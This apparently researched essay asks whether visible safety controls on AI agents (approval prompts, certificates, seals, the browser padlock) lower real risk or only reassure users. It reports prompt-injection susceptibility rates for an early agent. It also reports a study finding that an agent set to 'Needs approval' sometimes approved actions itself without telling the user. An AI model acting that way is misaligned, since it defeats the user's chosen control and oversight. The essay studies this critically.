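# Do Visible Safety Controls Increase the Adoption of AI Agents, or Only Reassure Users?

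## The claim and how it can be tested

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions in other software, rather than only answering questions. Operator, an early agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, used a web browser for its user by reading the screen and moving the cursor. OpenAI's safety report on the product, the *Operator System Card* (2025), includes an example in which a user tells Operator to email someone and request a password reset. Operator drafts the email, then stops to ask whether it should send it, and does so only if the user agrees.

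When OpenAI staff ran Operator without safeguards on 100 typical tasks, they counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. According to OpenAI, confirmation prompts cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test on 607 tasks, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. But a prompt only helps if the user reads the draft and notices the mistake, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites earlier research in which people who faced too many prompts often granted more permissions than they should have.

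Agents have changed a great deal since, but this step remains. OpenAI's current help page, *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, lists sending an email among the actions that may need extra review. The user may see a card that describes the action and offers to deny it, allow it once or allow similar actions from then on. Mistral's agent, Work, also stops before it sends anything through Gmail or Outlook. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, the user can then choose Continue, Always allow or Decline.

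### What users see and what they do not

Researchers define "agent" in slightly different ways. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, included only products that could work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside the conversation and handle loosely worded instructions. The ability to change things matters most here because an agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm when somebody acts on it.

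A visible control is a safety feature that the user sees, such as the approval message in the email example, a badge, an icon, a label, a setting or a stop button. A background control works without the user seeing it. One product can have both. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers a successor to Operator, describes confirmation prompts and a "watch mode" that pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user stops paying attention. It also describes automatic monitors that look for attacks and limits on what the agent's command line can fetch from the internet, which require nothing from the user.

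Outsiders often cannot see the background controls any better than users can. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but documentation of a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach) or similar isolation for only nine. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries in the index. Because they worked from public documents and letters to the developers, an agent may have a good control that the index does not record. Even so, when this information is missing, a customer comparing two agents has little information beyond what appears on the screen.

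### Two claims, often made as one

Business advisers now tell companies to put controls where users will see them. A guide to agent adoption from the Wharton business school (2026) treats the remaining barriers as mainly psychological. It advises companies to build agents that require approvals, and to show users where they can edit, pause, stop or reverse what the agent does. In the guide's figures, worries about control, such as being unable to audit the agent's process, made up 26% of the weight of the decision to adopt AI. Salesforce, which sells business software, argues for its own "human at the helm" controls with a survey in which 63% of workers said that human oversight would build their trust in AI.

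This advice tends to combine the claim that visible controls raise adoption with the claim that they lower actual risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. The two claims need separate tests because either can be true without the other. For example, the Wharton guide reports that creating a sense of ownership, such as by naming the agent, can increase adoption by up to 20%, but naming an agent doesn't stop it from sending an email to the wrong person. A company also earns money directly from adoption, but from lower risk only to the extent that customers or courts notice it.

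Security writer Bruce Schneier's *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) separates the reality of security, which depends on probabilities and on how well countermeasures work, from the feeling of security, which depends on people's reactions to both. Perceived risk, which is how likely and how severe the user believes harm to be, belongs to the feeling. Reassurance is a fall in perceived risk, whether or not actual risk falls too. Overtrust is trust greater than the product's actual safety warrants, a definition similar to the one in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), which follows the automation researchers Lee and See. Their aim was calibrated trust, in which confidence matches what the system can do. On that view, a feature that only raises trust is an improvement only for people who trusted too little.

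### A rule for the decision

A little arithmetic makes this more exact. Suppose that a person is deciding whether to hand a task to an agent. Let V be the value of the finished task, c the effort of using the agent and its controls, and L the loss if the agent does harm. Let p̂ (read "p-hat") be the chance of harm that the person believes in. The person adopts the agent if

V − c − p̂L > 0.

What the person gets on average depends instead on p, the true chance of harm:

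V − c − pL.

Perceived risk is then p̂L and actual risk is pL. A person overtrusts the agent when p̂ is lower than p. A control can change p̂, p and c separately.

Suppose a person could give an AI agent a task worth $20, which would take $2 of effort and could cause a $1,000 loss. If they put the chance of harm at 3%, their expected value is 20 − 2 − 30 = −$12, and they decline. The company then adds an approval prompt, which takes another $1 of effort but lowers the person's estimate of harm to 1%. The expected value is now 20 − 3 − 10 = $7, so they adopt the agent. Whether that is a good decision depends on the actual chance of harm, which they don't know.

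| True chance of harm with the control | What the person expects | What the person gets on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, as before: the control changed only the feeling | +7 | −13 |
| 1%: the control lowered the true chance as well | +7 | +7 |
| 0.5%, as it had been all along | +7 | +12 |

The control protects nobody in the top or bottom row. In the bottom row, the person still ends up $12 better off than by declining, because their original fear was six times too large. In the top row, the person was right to decline, and the control led to a loss. Reassurance alone therefore helps people when their fear was exaggerated and harms them when it was not. With these numbers, the dividing line is a true chance of 1.7%, where the average loss equals the $17 left after effort.

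The bottom row is Schneier's defence of what he named security theater, meaning measures that mainly affect how safe people feel. His example was the electronic bracelet that sets off an alarm if someone takes a newborn out of a maternity ward. About 233 abductions had occurred in the United States over 22 years, or roughly one for every 375,000 births, while one infant in 145 died of other causes. He concluded that the bracelets mostly served to reassure mothers and that this was a sensible use of a cheap device. He also warned that companies and politicians more often use such measures to make people feel safe without doing the work of making them safe.

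*The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* (Schneier, 2008) argues that feeling and reality converge when people see enough examples, good and bad, and when emotion does not get in the way. Users of agents accumulate examples slowly, so experience may not soon correct a wrong estimate of risk. If the true chance of harm is 1% per task, about 90% of people who hand over ten tasks will see no harm. If it is 3%, about 74% will see none. Most users in both groups would therefore have the same reason to feel confident.

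The rule is a simplification. It assumes that people weigh a small chance of a large loss only by its average, which many do not, and it leaves out harm to others, such as the person who should have received a misdirected email. It also holds L fixed. Suppose the reassured person moves on to tasks that are worth no more than before but where the possible loss is $3,000. The average result is then −13, the same as in the top row of the table, even though the control did cut the chance of harm to 1%.

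For some people, p̂ hardly matters because V is so large. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. One business owner had relied on a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it failed ten hours before the meeting. She had to make the presentation herself, but she kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her so much in the rest of her life. Many other participants made similar trade-offs. A visible control can add little for users like her, who adopt with or without it. These findings may not carry over fully to agents, because the study recruited people who already used AI every day, which left out anyone who had given up after a bad error, and because a chatbot's mistakes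 are usually easier to undo than a payment.

### Visible or unseen, protective or not

A control may or may not be visible, and it may or may not protect. The four resulting combinations affect different terms of the rule.

A control that is both visible and protective lowers p̂ and p, but it usually takes the user some effort. The purchase approval in ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature for OpenAI's agents, is a fair example. At the feature's launch in November, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the user reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase, then approves it with a check such as Face ID. This step protects users only to the extent that they review those details.

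The same product also has a control that protects users without being seen. After the user approves a purchase, the payment network issues a token, a stand-in card number, so that neither the agent nor the shop handles the real card details. This lowers p, requires no effort from the user, and works just as well for someone who approves without reading. By itself, it does not change p̂. If a background control cut the true chance of harm in the example above from 3% to 0.1%, a person who still believed it was 3% would expect to lose $12 on average, decline, and miss an average gain of $17. A company can announce such a control, as OpenAI did with the token, and the announcement then serves as a visible control.

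Michael and Roesner found the reverse case, a visible control that did not do what users would expect. In May and June 2026 they tested how five commercial agents apply the permissions that users set. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had a setting labeled "Needs approval", but under that setting it sometimes approved actions itself without notifying the user, in one instance the creation of an email draft. They found a similar pattern elsewhere and wrote that defaulting to prompts "creates the *appearance* of control" while actual control shrinks. This instance is mild, since Claude only created a draft and an automatic reviewer seems to have made the decision. Still, a user who chose that setting to approve each action personally did not get to do so. Stop buttons can also fall short. Mistral warns that it can't guarantee its own will work, because the button can't stop an action that has already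 reached another system.

The remaining combination is a control that is neither visible nor protective. Examples are hard to find because companies don't advertise such controls, but an early measure in Operator, written instructions to the model, comes close. OpenAI tested the agent on 31 prompt injections, attacks that use text on a web page or in an email to give the agent instructions its user never gave. The agent was susceptible in 62% of cases with no defence, 47% with only the written instructions, and 23% with the full set of measures. Users could not have told these three versions apart by looking at the screen.

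### Three kinds of adoption

Adoption can mean starting to use a product, continuing to use it, or handing it more and riskier tasks. Advice on visible controls seldom specifies which, and the same control can affect them in different ways. A new user sees an approval prompt a few times and may find it comforting, while a regular user has to deal with one at every purchase and every email. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) describes this trade-off in devices that help people take their medicines, where confirmation can preserve the user's oversight but may add effort in routine use. A prompt could therefore increase the number of people who start using an agent and reduce the number who continue.

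For the third kind of adoption, a visible control may succeed when the user switches it off. ChatGPT's permission settings run from "Always ask" through levels that let the agent read, or take low-risk actions, without asking, up to "Allow all actions", which OpenAI offers only for some apps and accounts. At each step up, the agent can do more on its own and the user sees fewer prompts. Constantin reported that OpenAI expects Wallet to develop the same way, with users eventually handing over purchases entirely within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Whether it is wise to switch the control off depends on p at that point, and so on the background controls that remain.

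### What different kinds of evidence can show

The Wharton and Salesforce figures are about AI at work today, but the Salesforce figure is a stated preference. What people say they would choose can differ a good deal from their revealed preference, which is what they choose in practice. Answering a survey question takes no effort, and this one mentions human oversight but not the effort of exercising it, so respondents don't have to weigh c. The survey also covered trust, but trust is only one influence on use. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), trust guides the intention to rely on a system, while actual reliance also depends on such things as saving time and reducing workload. In the study by Beacock and colleagues, a medical student kept using a chatbot after it gave him a false figure for an investment, and said his trust could not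 be broken because he had never had any.

Self-reports are also a weak measure where safety is concerned, because a high trust score is good if the product is safe and bad if it is not, and the score doesn't show which is the case. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) reports that much research still measures trust as a single overall rating, although whether trust is calibrated depends on how it compares with what the system can do.

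Laboratory studies can do better on this point, because the experimenter sets the true chance of harm and can compare it with what participants believe. If the experimenter randomly assigns who sees the control, a difference between the groups is an effect of the control. But a laboratory cannot easily supply a real V and a real L, because participants are usually spending pretend money or the experimenter's money. They also give a message unusual attention because someone has asked them to look at it.

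Usage logs, by contrast, record what large numbers of people did with their own email and cards over months, so they are the best source on whether people keep using an agent and how much they hand over to it. But people choose their own settings. If users who keep every prompt switched on suffer fewer losses, the prompts may be the cause, or these users may be careful people with routine tasks. Logs also leave out everyone who looked at the product and declined it, and they do not show whether someone who clicked "Allow" had read the message.

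The strongest evidence on whether a control raises adoption comes from randomised field trials, in which a company shows the control to some of its real customers and not to others. But these trials measure customers' choices, which reflect p̂, not p. In the example above, the person who later loses $13 and the one who later gains $12 both adopt, so a trial that recorded only sign-ups would treat both as successes. To learn about safety, the trial must also count harms, which are rare. Under the usual statistical standards (80% power at the 5% level), detecting a fall in the chance of harm from 3% to 1% takes nearly 800 people in each group, and detecting a fall from 0.3% to 0.1% takes nearly 8,000. A trial large enough to show that a badge or prompt increased adoption can therefore easily be too small to show whether it changed the rate of harm.

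## Trust seals and certificates

Online retailers have already tested one visible control, the trust seal, in randomised trials of this kind. A trust seal is a website badge from a third party stating that the site meets some standard, usually for privacy, security or honest trading. Shoppers have little else to go on when they do not know a shop, and in *Why so skeptical?*, Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024) describe seals as the longest-used and most widespread way of easing that uncertainty. Other work has examined how sites with seals behaved, so the evidence covers both adoption and safety, although from separate studies of different seals.

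### How a site gets a seal

*Two Essays on Trust in Supply Chain Management* (Özpolat, 2011) describes how one large seal company certifies retailers. The company reviews each applicant's finances, identity and business record. A retailer that passes pays a fee, and the company adds code to the retailer's pages. The code displays the badge and reports each transaction back, so the company can keep monitoring the site. Shoppers can click the badge to confirm that the membership is real. Lins and colleagues put the usual cost of a seal at $2,500 to $75,000 a year.

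Shoppers often misunderstand what a seal means. Lins and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of consumers wrongly assumed that the certifier had approved the shop's business practices. Some sites also copy badges they never earned. *Do Trust Badges Work?*, a post on the Trust Signals marketing blog, reports a 2023 survey by the research firm Baymard in which a homemade "Secure Checkout" badge beat several genuine but less familiar security seals. The image of a badge can lower perceived risk whether or not anyone has checked the shop.

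### What a seal does to sales

In *The State of Ecommerce Trust in 2026* (2026), a survey by TrustedSite, which sells trust seals, 82% of shoppers say that a verified third-party badge makes them more likely to trust an unfamiliar site. This is a stated preference, but two randomised experiments measured what shoppers did with their money.

The first experiment, reported in *The value of third-party assurance seals in online retailing* (Özpolat, Gao and colleagues, 2013), covered 9,098 shopping sessions at a single online retailer. A large seal company ran it, and the paper found strong evidence that the seal made a purchase more likely. The second experiment was far bigger and measured the size of the effect across many shops. Between January and October 2007, a seal company switched its badge on or off at random for visitors to 493 retailers that it had already certified. Özpolat's dissertation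 analyses the 288,169 carts that shoppers filled and then either paid for or abandoned.

Shoppers who saw the seal completed 25.1% of their carts, compared with 23.3% for those who did not. The seal added about 1.8 sales for every 100 carts, or 7.5% more sales. Using a regression that adjusts for the retailer's size, the value of the cart and the type of product, Özpolat estimates that the seal raised the odds of completing a cart by 15.5%, which would mean about 11% more revenue for a typical shop. The true figure may lie between the two, because the seal happened to be shown slightly more often at small retailers, where shoppers complete fewer carts anyway. Both estimates are well below the 20% increase in transactions that the seal company VeriSign advertised at the time and the "up to" 29% that its rival TRUSTe advertised.

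All 493 retailers had passed the same review, and each remained a member whether or not a given visitor saw the badge. The true chance of being cheated was therefore the same for visitors who saw the badge and those who didn't, except perhaps for some shoppers who could claim a purchase bond through the seal. In the adoption rule, the badge changed p̂ but not p, so the trial measured the effect of reassurance almost in isolation. The extra buyers may have been right to be reassured, since the retailers had been reviewed, but no one recorded what happened to their orders.

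#### Which shops and shoppers gained

The effect was concentrated among the retailers that shoppers knew least about. In Özpolat's model, the badge's estimated effect for a retailer of average size was 0.144 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to the 15.5% gain. For a retailer one standard deviation larger, with about $3.2 million of sales in the data, the estimate falls by 0.160 to −0.016, or roughly zero. This fits the finding by Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus that certification is most valuable when few sellers have it, when many similar products compete, and when the seller has no established reputation.

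New customers also responded more than returning ones. Among shoppers who had never bought from the shop before, the seal raised the odds of a purchase by about 48%, and the model's estimate of the effect falls to roughly zero by the fourth previous purchase. These numbers need more caution than the overall result because Özpolat could identify returning customers only by their email addresses. The analysis therefore leaves out anyone who gave up before entering one, and the seal may have affected who got that far.

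Özpolat and Jank (2015), in *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals*, report the same pattern for small retailers and new shoppers from the same data. They add that seals have a larger effect on expensive carts, but only late in the shopping process. The dissertation had found no effect of cart value in the same carts, so a new trial would have to confirm this result.

Their best-known finding is that more than two seals can lower purchases. In the dissertation's estimates, the odds of a sale were 11 or 12% higher at retailers displaying one or two other seals than at those displaying none, but 3% lower with three and 26% lower with four. Özpolat suggests that a row of seals may confuse or tire shoppers, or make the seller look disreputable and desperate. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not test them. The seal company randomised only its own seal, while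 the retailers chose the others. Only about 3% of the retailers, some 15 shops, displayed three or more, and they may have sold less for reasons unrelated to the seals.

### Were the certified sites safer?

The sales trials did not measure harm. The best evidence on harm comes from the economist Benjamin Edelman, who studied TRUSTe, then the best-known privacy seal. To get the seal, a site had to disclose how it collected and used personal data and agree to a complaints procedure. Edelman reported in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* (2006) that 5.4% of TRUSTe's certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites.

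The later paper, *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009), gives the counts behind these percentages, and they match. Edelman looked up about half a million of the web's most visited sites in the records of SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software gave every web form a new email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed every program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Of 924 TRUSTe sites, 50 failed (5.4%), compared with 13,148 of 528,457 uncertified sites (2.5%).

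Maxmoolah, one of the 50, promised free gifts for completing partner offers. A tester who gave it an email address received 485 messages a week. Another, Direct Revenue, made advertising software that could install itself without consent and disguised itself as a printer driver to avoid removal.

Edelman considered whether popular or complicated sites might both fail more tests and be more likely to seek a seal. The gap remained after he adjusted for traffic and type of site, and was smaller but still present among sites that offered downloads or email forms. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

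His data allow a simple test of what the seal was worth as information. A badge should make a shopper more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy).

In Edelman's counts, 874 of 516,183 trustworthy sites (0.17%) had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 50 of 13,198 untrustworthy sites (0.38%). A shopper who knew these numbers and then saw the seal should therefore have raised the estimated chance of a bad site from 2.5% to 5.4%. Most certified sites were still harmless, so a shopper who trusted the seal would usually have come to no harm.

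### How a lax check attracts bad sites

Edelman explains the result by adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the worse sellers most. A seal makes shoppers who cannot tell honest sites from dishonest ones more willing to buy, register or download, so any site has some reason to want one. A famous shop has the least to gain because shoppers already trust it. A site without a good reputation has more to gain, whether it is an honest newcomer or a business that makes its money from spam.

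A thorough check would reject a spammer or make it give up the practices that earn its money, so the badge would be harder for bad sites to get than for good ones. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own statements and on user complaints. A dishonest site could therefore get the badge for about the same fee and effort as an honest one, and the badge was at least as useful to it.

The certifier's income makes this worse. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from an applicant it rejected. A stricter standard would have reduced its fees immediately, while any damage to the badge's reputation from a lax one would have come later and slowly. Its enforcement record fits that incentive. Edelman found that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. He also counted 3,416 user complaints from January 2003 onward, none of which led TRUSTe to require a member to change its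 practices.

According to Edelman, sites still pay for the seal because some shoppers are slow to learn to ignore it. If these shoppers judge a seal by the companies that carried it years ago, later and less trustworthy members benefit from the reputation of the first ones. TRUSTe's best-known members included Microsoft and eBay. None of the 28 sites on its list in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 sites listed in January 2006 did. (The 5.4% figure covers only the members among the most visited sites.) The trend is suggestive, but Edelman had only recent test results and had to assume that a site that behaved badly in 2006 had also behaved badly when it joined.

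#### Why BBBOnLine did better

BBBOnLine was the privacy seal of the Better Business Bureau, a network of local organisations that handle complaints about businesses. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in Edelman's sample were untrustworthy, about 1%. It also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, so fees alone cannot explain TRUSTe's result. The difference lay in BBBOnLine's checks, which required an applicant to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet some three dozen privacy rules. The evaluators often worked near the businesses they assessed.

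BBBOnLine's advantage over uncertified sites could be chance, since there were only three bad sites. In Edelman's analysis of sites with downloads or email forms, the estimate for BBBOnLine turns negative but is not statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that its seal did not attract bad sites the way TRUSTe's did.

The programme's careful checks were slow, and it had a backlog of applicants. It had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote, and it later closed to new applicants. The Bureau's other seal, for reliability, had about fifty thousand members. The Bureau examined each of them less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy. A certifier that wants its badge on most of a market therefore has a reason to check less, apart from the fees.

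### TRUSTe's reply and the case against it

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It also objected to the use of SiteAdvisor as the measure. It considered SiteAdvisor a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy, and said it tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. Of the four sites Edelman had singled out, TRUSTe said that Direct Revenue and Maxmoolah had left the programme, that it had listed a third by mistake and never certified it, and that the fourth would have to submit its software to a new test.

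Edelman answered that Maxmoolah had held the seal for at least 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least eight, and that both had behaved badly all along. The figures on rejections and changes do not settle the matter, because a group that started out worse than average could remain so even if every member improved on joining. Carolyn Hodge, speaking for TRUSTe in the comments below its reply, said the company's job was to make firms change their practices, while Edelman's was "to weed out the bad guys". Changing firms' practices is a defensible aim for a privacy programme, but a poor basis for a badge that shoppers take to mean the bad firms have been removed.

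The objection to Edelman's measure is stronger. TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy disclosures, and a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking them. Edelman's numbers show that the seal was a bad guide to what users care about, but not that TRUSTe broke its promises.

In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed private seals, including TRUSTe's, as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. In 2014 it brought a case against TRUSTe for failing to carry out the annual rechecks the company had promised. According to Lins and colleagues, more than 1,000 websites displayed the seal without an adequate assessment, and the case cost TRUSTe $200,000, about what 25 members paid in a year at the top rate Edelman lists. The Commission held TRUSTe to its own description of its service, so the case did not depend on SiteAdvisor or on anyone's idea of a trustworthy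 site.

### When shoppers doubt the badge

Scandals of this sort can also reduce trust in the shops that display the seal. Lins and colleagues tested how this happens in an online experiment with 757 people. Participants who thought that a seal was unreliable, or that its issuer lacked expertise, honesty or independence, became sceptical of it. They then felt less protected by the company displaying it and mistrusted that company more. Their suspicion that the company was using the seal to manipulate them explained part of the effect.

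The experiment measured perceptions, not purchases, so it does not show how many sales a shop would lose by displaying a discredited seal. It does show that a badge can raise p̂ as well as lower it. Shoppers are right to be sceptical of a badge with nothing behind it, but the same scepticism hurts honest shops, which pay for the certificate and then share the certifier's bad reputation. The shopping carts in the big sales trial also date from 2007, before the case against TRUSTe, so a badge may do less for a shop today.

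### Certificates for AI systems

Researchers have since put similar badges on AI systems, with mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) summarises two of the main experiments. Scharowski and colleagues (2023) found that a label raised trust in AI, while Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that it did. Wischnewski's team suggested that a label helps a system that people trust only moderately, but adds little once their trust passes a certain level. That would match Özpolat's finding that the seal did nothing for large retailers, but Wischnewski's team proposed the explanation after seeing its own results.

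Participants in the Wischnewski study rated a seal for formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof that the software behaves as specified, as more important than seals for transparency or training data. But the formal verification seal did not make them trust the AI more. In the shopping surveys, too, what people called important differed from what influenced them.

Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, about labels that graded AI models on qualities such as accuracy and energy use. The interviewees liked how simple the labels were, and their trust depended largely on how usable the labels were and how credible the issuer was. One compared the label to those on washing machines and called it very consumer-friendly, "if what it says is true".

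Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then described three driving aids, for planning, parking and steering. The choice of word made no significant difference to how people judged the scenarios or to their intention to use the technology. Those who read "trustworthy" rated the AI as easier to use and more benevolent, but with thirteen comparisons, one or two such differences can arise by chance. Everyone saw one label or the other, so the study cannot show the effect of a label compared with none.

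The fullest test, *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), measured a decision as well as a rating. It asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to an adviser at an online bank. (The abstract says €10,000, but the experiment used €100,000.) Each participant got one of four advisers: an AI with no information about its quality; an AI certified by TÜV, a German testing body best known for car inspections; an AI with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly; or a certified human.

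| Adviser | Trust, on a scale of 1 to 5 | Average sum handed over | Median sum handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Trust was practically the same across the three AI advisers, and if anything slightly lower for the two with an assurance. The sums rose a little with each level of assurance, but the differences could easily be due to chance. People felt they had a clearer idea of how the adviser worked when it came with a proof, but they did not trust it more.

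Tausch and colleagues then told half the participants that the adviser had earned 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after the gain, a very large effect. Participants took the result as evidence about the adviser even though they had read that market conditions were partly responsible. A proof is much better evidence of whether software works than one run of returns, but participants gave the returns more weight.

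Users of agents may make the same mistake. Ten tasks without visible harm are weak evidence about a small risk, but they may well influence a user more than any certificate, good or bad.

None of these null results rules out a modest effect. Participants entrusted about €4,300, or 8%, more to the verified AI than to the AI without assurance. With roughly 130 people per group, the data are compatible with anything from about €3,000 less to €12,000 more. An effect the size of the one in the shopping trial would have gone unnoticed, since detecting it takes about 9,300 real shopping carts per group by the usual statistical standards. The money in the Tausch study was also imaginary, and people with nothing to lose have little reason to study a certificate. Still, the experiments make it unlikely that a badge alone will greatly change how much people trust an AI system.

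### A certificate for agents

The most prominent scheme for agents is AIUC-1, a standard published by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. The *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* from BSI, the British standards body, combines a structured audit with adversarial testing, in which testers attack the agent to see whether it misbehaves. On paper, this is much stricter than TRUSTe's reliance on what applicants declared.

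Insurance also backs the AIUC certificate, according to Fini's *AIUC-1*, a glossary entry by a company that sells customer-support agents. The web seals lacked such backing. TRUSTe's terms told users not to rely on its certificates, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. Edelman proposed making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes. If a careless AIUC certificate costs the insurer money, someone in the arrangement has a reason to reject bad applicants. The strength of that reason depends on which harms the policy covers and whom it pays.

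Other features of AIUC-1 look more like those of the web shop seals. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a site about software quality, notes that the standard is a commercial initiative of one small company. Zeltser, who writes on security, notes that AIUC itself accredits the auditors, whereas the international standard ISO 42001 works through accredited certification bodies. Rechecks matter more for agents than they did for web shops, because a developer can replace the model inside an agent soon after the audit without any change to the badge.

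No published study appears to have tested whether AIUC-1, or any other certificate for agents, increases uptake or reduces harm. The effect on uptake would be fairly easy to test, because a marketplace that lists agents could show the badge to some customers and not others. *The Value of Platform Endorsement* (Bairathi, Zhang and Lambrecht, 2024) analyses an experiment of this kind with an endorsement badge on a freelance platform. According to Platform Papers' *One Badge, Many Winners*, the platform randomly chose which of 598,772 users would see the badge over 27 days. The badge worked best on users who were already inclined to buy, whereas Özpolat's seal worked best on newcomers, so an agent company cannot safely assume that either result applies to its product. The freelance badge also marked quality rather than safety.

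Harm is harder to measure. Edelman could run automatic tests on all 924 certified sites. There are far fewer widely used agents, and their developers leave much of their safety information unpublished. An evaluator could still give certified and uncertified agents the same tasks and attacks and count the failures. To guard against adverse selection, the evaluator would also have to include agents whose developers never applied for a certificate.

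## The browser padlock

With a trust seal, it is hard to separate the shopper's mistake from the certifier's, because certifiers sometimes approved sites that didn't deserve it. The browser padlock largely avoids this problem because the browser checks each connection itself, so the lock is almost always accurate. Since the 1990s, browsers have shown a small lock when a connection uses HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. The lock can still mislead people who think it means more than an encrypted connection.

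### What HTTPS protects

Data sent over plain HTTP passes through a Wi-Fi router, an internet provider and other machines, and whoever controls any of them can read or change it. Under HTTPS, the browser checks the site's certificate, a digital document in which an organisation called a certification authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to a particular domain name. The browser and the site also agree on secret keys and use them to encrypt what they send each other. This prevents someone on the same café Wi-Fi from reading a password or inserting malicious code into the page.

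An applicant for an ordinary certificate only has to prove control of the domain, as Thompson, Shelton and colleagues explain in *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), so the certificate does not show that the site is honest. A thief who registers a misspelled version of a bank's address controls that domain and can easily get a valid certificate. The padlock beside the fake bank's address then correctly indicates that no one else can read the victim's password on its way to the thief. In the adoption rule, HTTPS therefore lowers p, the true chance of harm, for eavesdropping but not for fraud.

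### How people read the icon

In 2021, Google tested the effect of removing the padlock from its Chrome browser. *It builds trust with the customers*, by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, describes an online survey in which 1,880 American Chrome users saw a picture of an unfamiliar web shop. They were randomly assigned to see the shop's address with the padlock beside it, with a neutral icon of the kind that usually opens settings, or with no icon.

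At the end of the survey, participants chose from a list of possible meanings for the padlock. Only 11% chose a secure connection and nothing else, 59% chose it along with other meanings, and 30% did not choose it. The 11% figure is strict because it excludes anyone who also ticked the vague statement that "the website is secure". But 51% expected it to be safe to enter data on the site, which the icon cannot show. Fiona Carroll, a researcher at Cardiff Metropolitan University, reports in ScienceAlert that she found a similar gap using an open question. Of the 463 people who answered, 63% thought they knew what the padlock meant, and 7% gave the correct meaning.

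The icon made a large difference to what people said they would do:

| Icon beside the address | Would probably continue the order | Mentioned the padlock or its absence | Would continue, among those who mentioned it | Would continue, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 44% | 89% | 63% |
| Neutral icon | 53% | 23% | 21% | about 63% |
| No icon | 50% | 26% | 17% | 61% |

(The last figure for the neutral icon is calculated from the others in its row.) The icon hardly mattered among people who did not mention the padlock. Nearly all of the drop came from the quarter of participants who noticed that it was missing. Some of them may have already disliked the shop and looked for a reason, but that can't explain the difference between 74% and 50%, because participants were randomly assigned.

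Among participants who mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misunderstood it agreed that the shop seemed trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. This is a correlation, and trusting people may be more inclined to read a reassuring meaning into an icon. The difference still fits the definition of overtrust, since nothing in the padlock supports the extra confidence.

Von Zezschwitz and his colleagues then showed all participants the panel that opens when a user clicks the icon, which states that the connection is secure. Among those who had noticed a missing padlock, the share who would continue rose to 78%. The researchers concluded that browsers should make this panel easier to find. The panel is more precise than the icon, but these participants still took a fact about the connection as a reason to buy from the shop. Users could make the same mistake with a label stating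 that an AI agent runs in a sandbox. Even if the agent cannot reach the rest of the user's computer, it could still email the wrong person.

### What people do when the padlock disappears

Around 2006, American banks were adding visible controls to their login pages, partly because they hoped reassured customers would do more of their banking online. *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) tested whether such controls protected anyone. The researchers gave 67 customers of one bank a laptop and a list of banking tasks. Twenty-eight customers used their own accounts, and the rest played a role with a test account. The researchers removed signs of safety at successive logins, although the connection to the bank remained secure throughout.

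The researchers first removed the padlock and the "https" in the address. All 63 participants whose behaviour they could verify entered their passwords, including 27 who were using their own accounts. None mentioned the missing signs when asked about difficulties. Each customer had chosen a picture in advance, which the bank told them to check before every login. The researchers next replaced this picture with a notice that the feature was being upgraded, and 58 of 60 participants still logged in.

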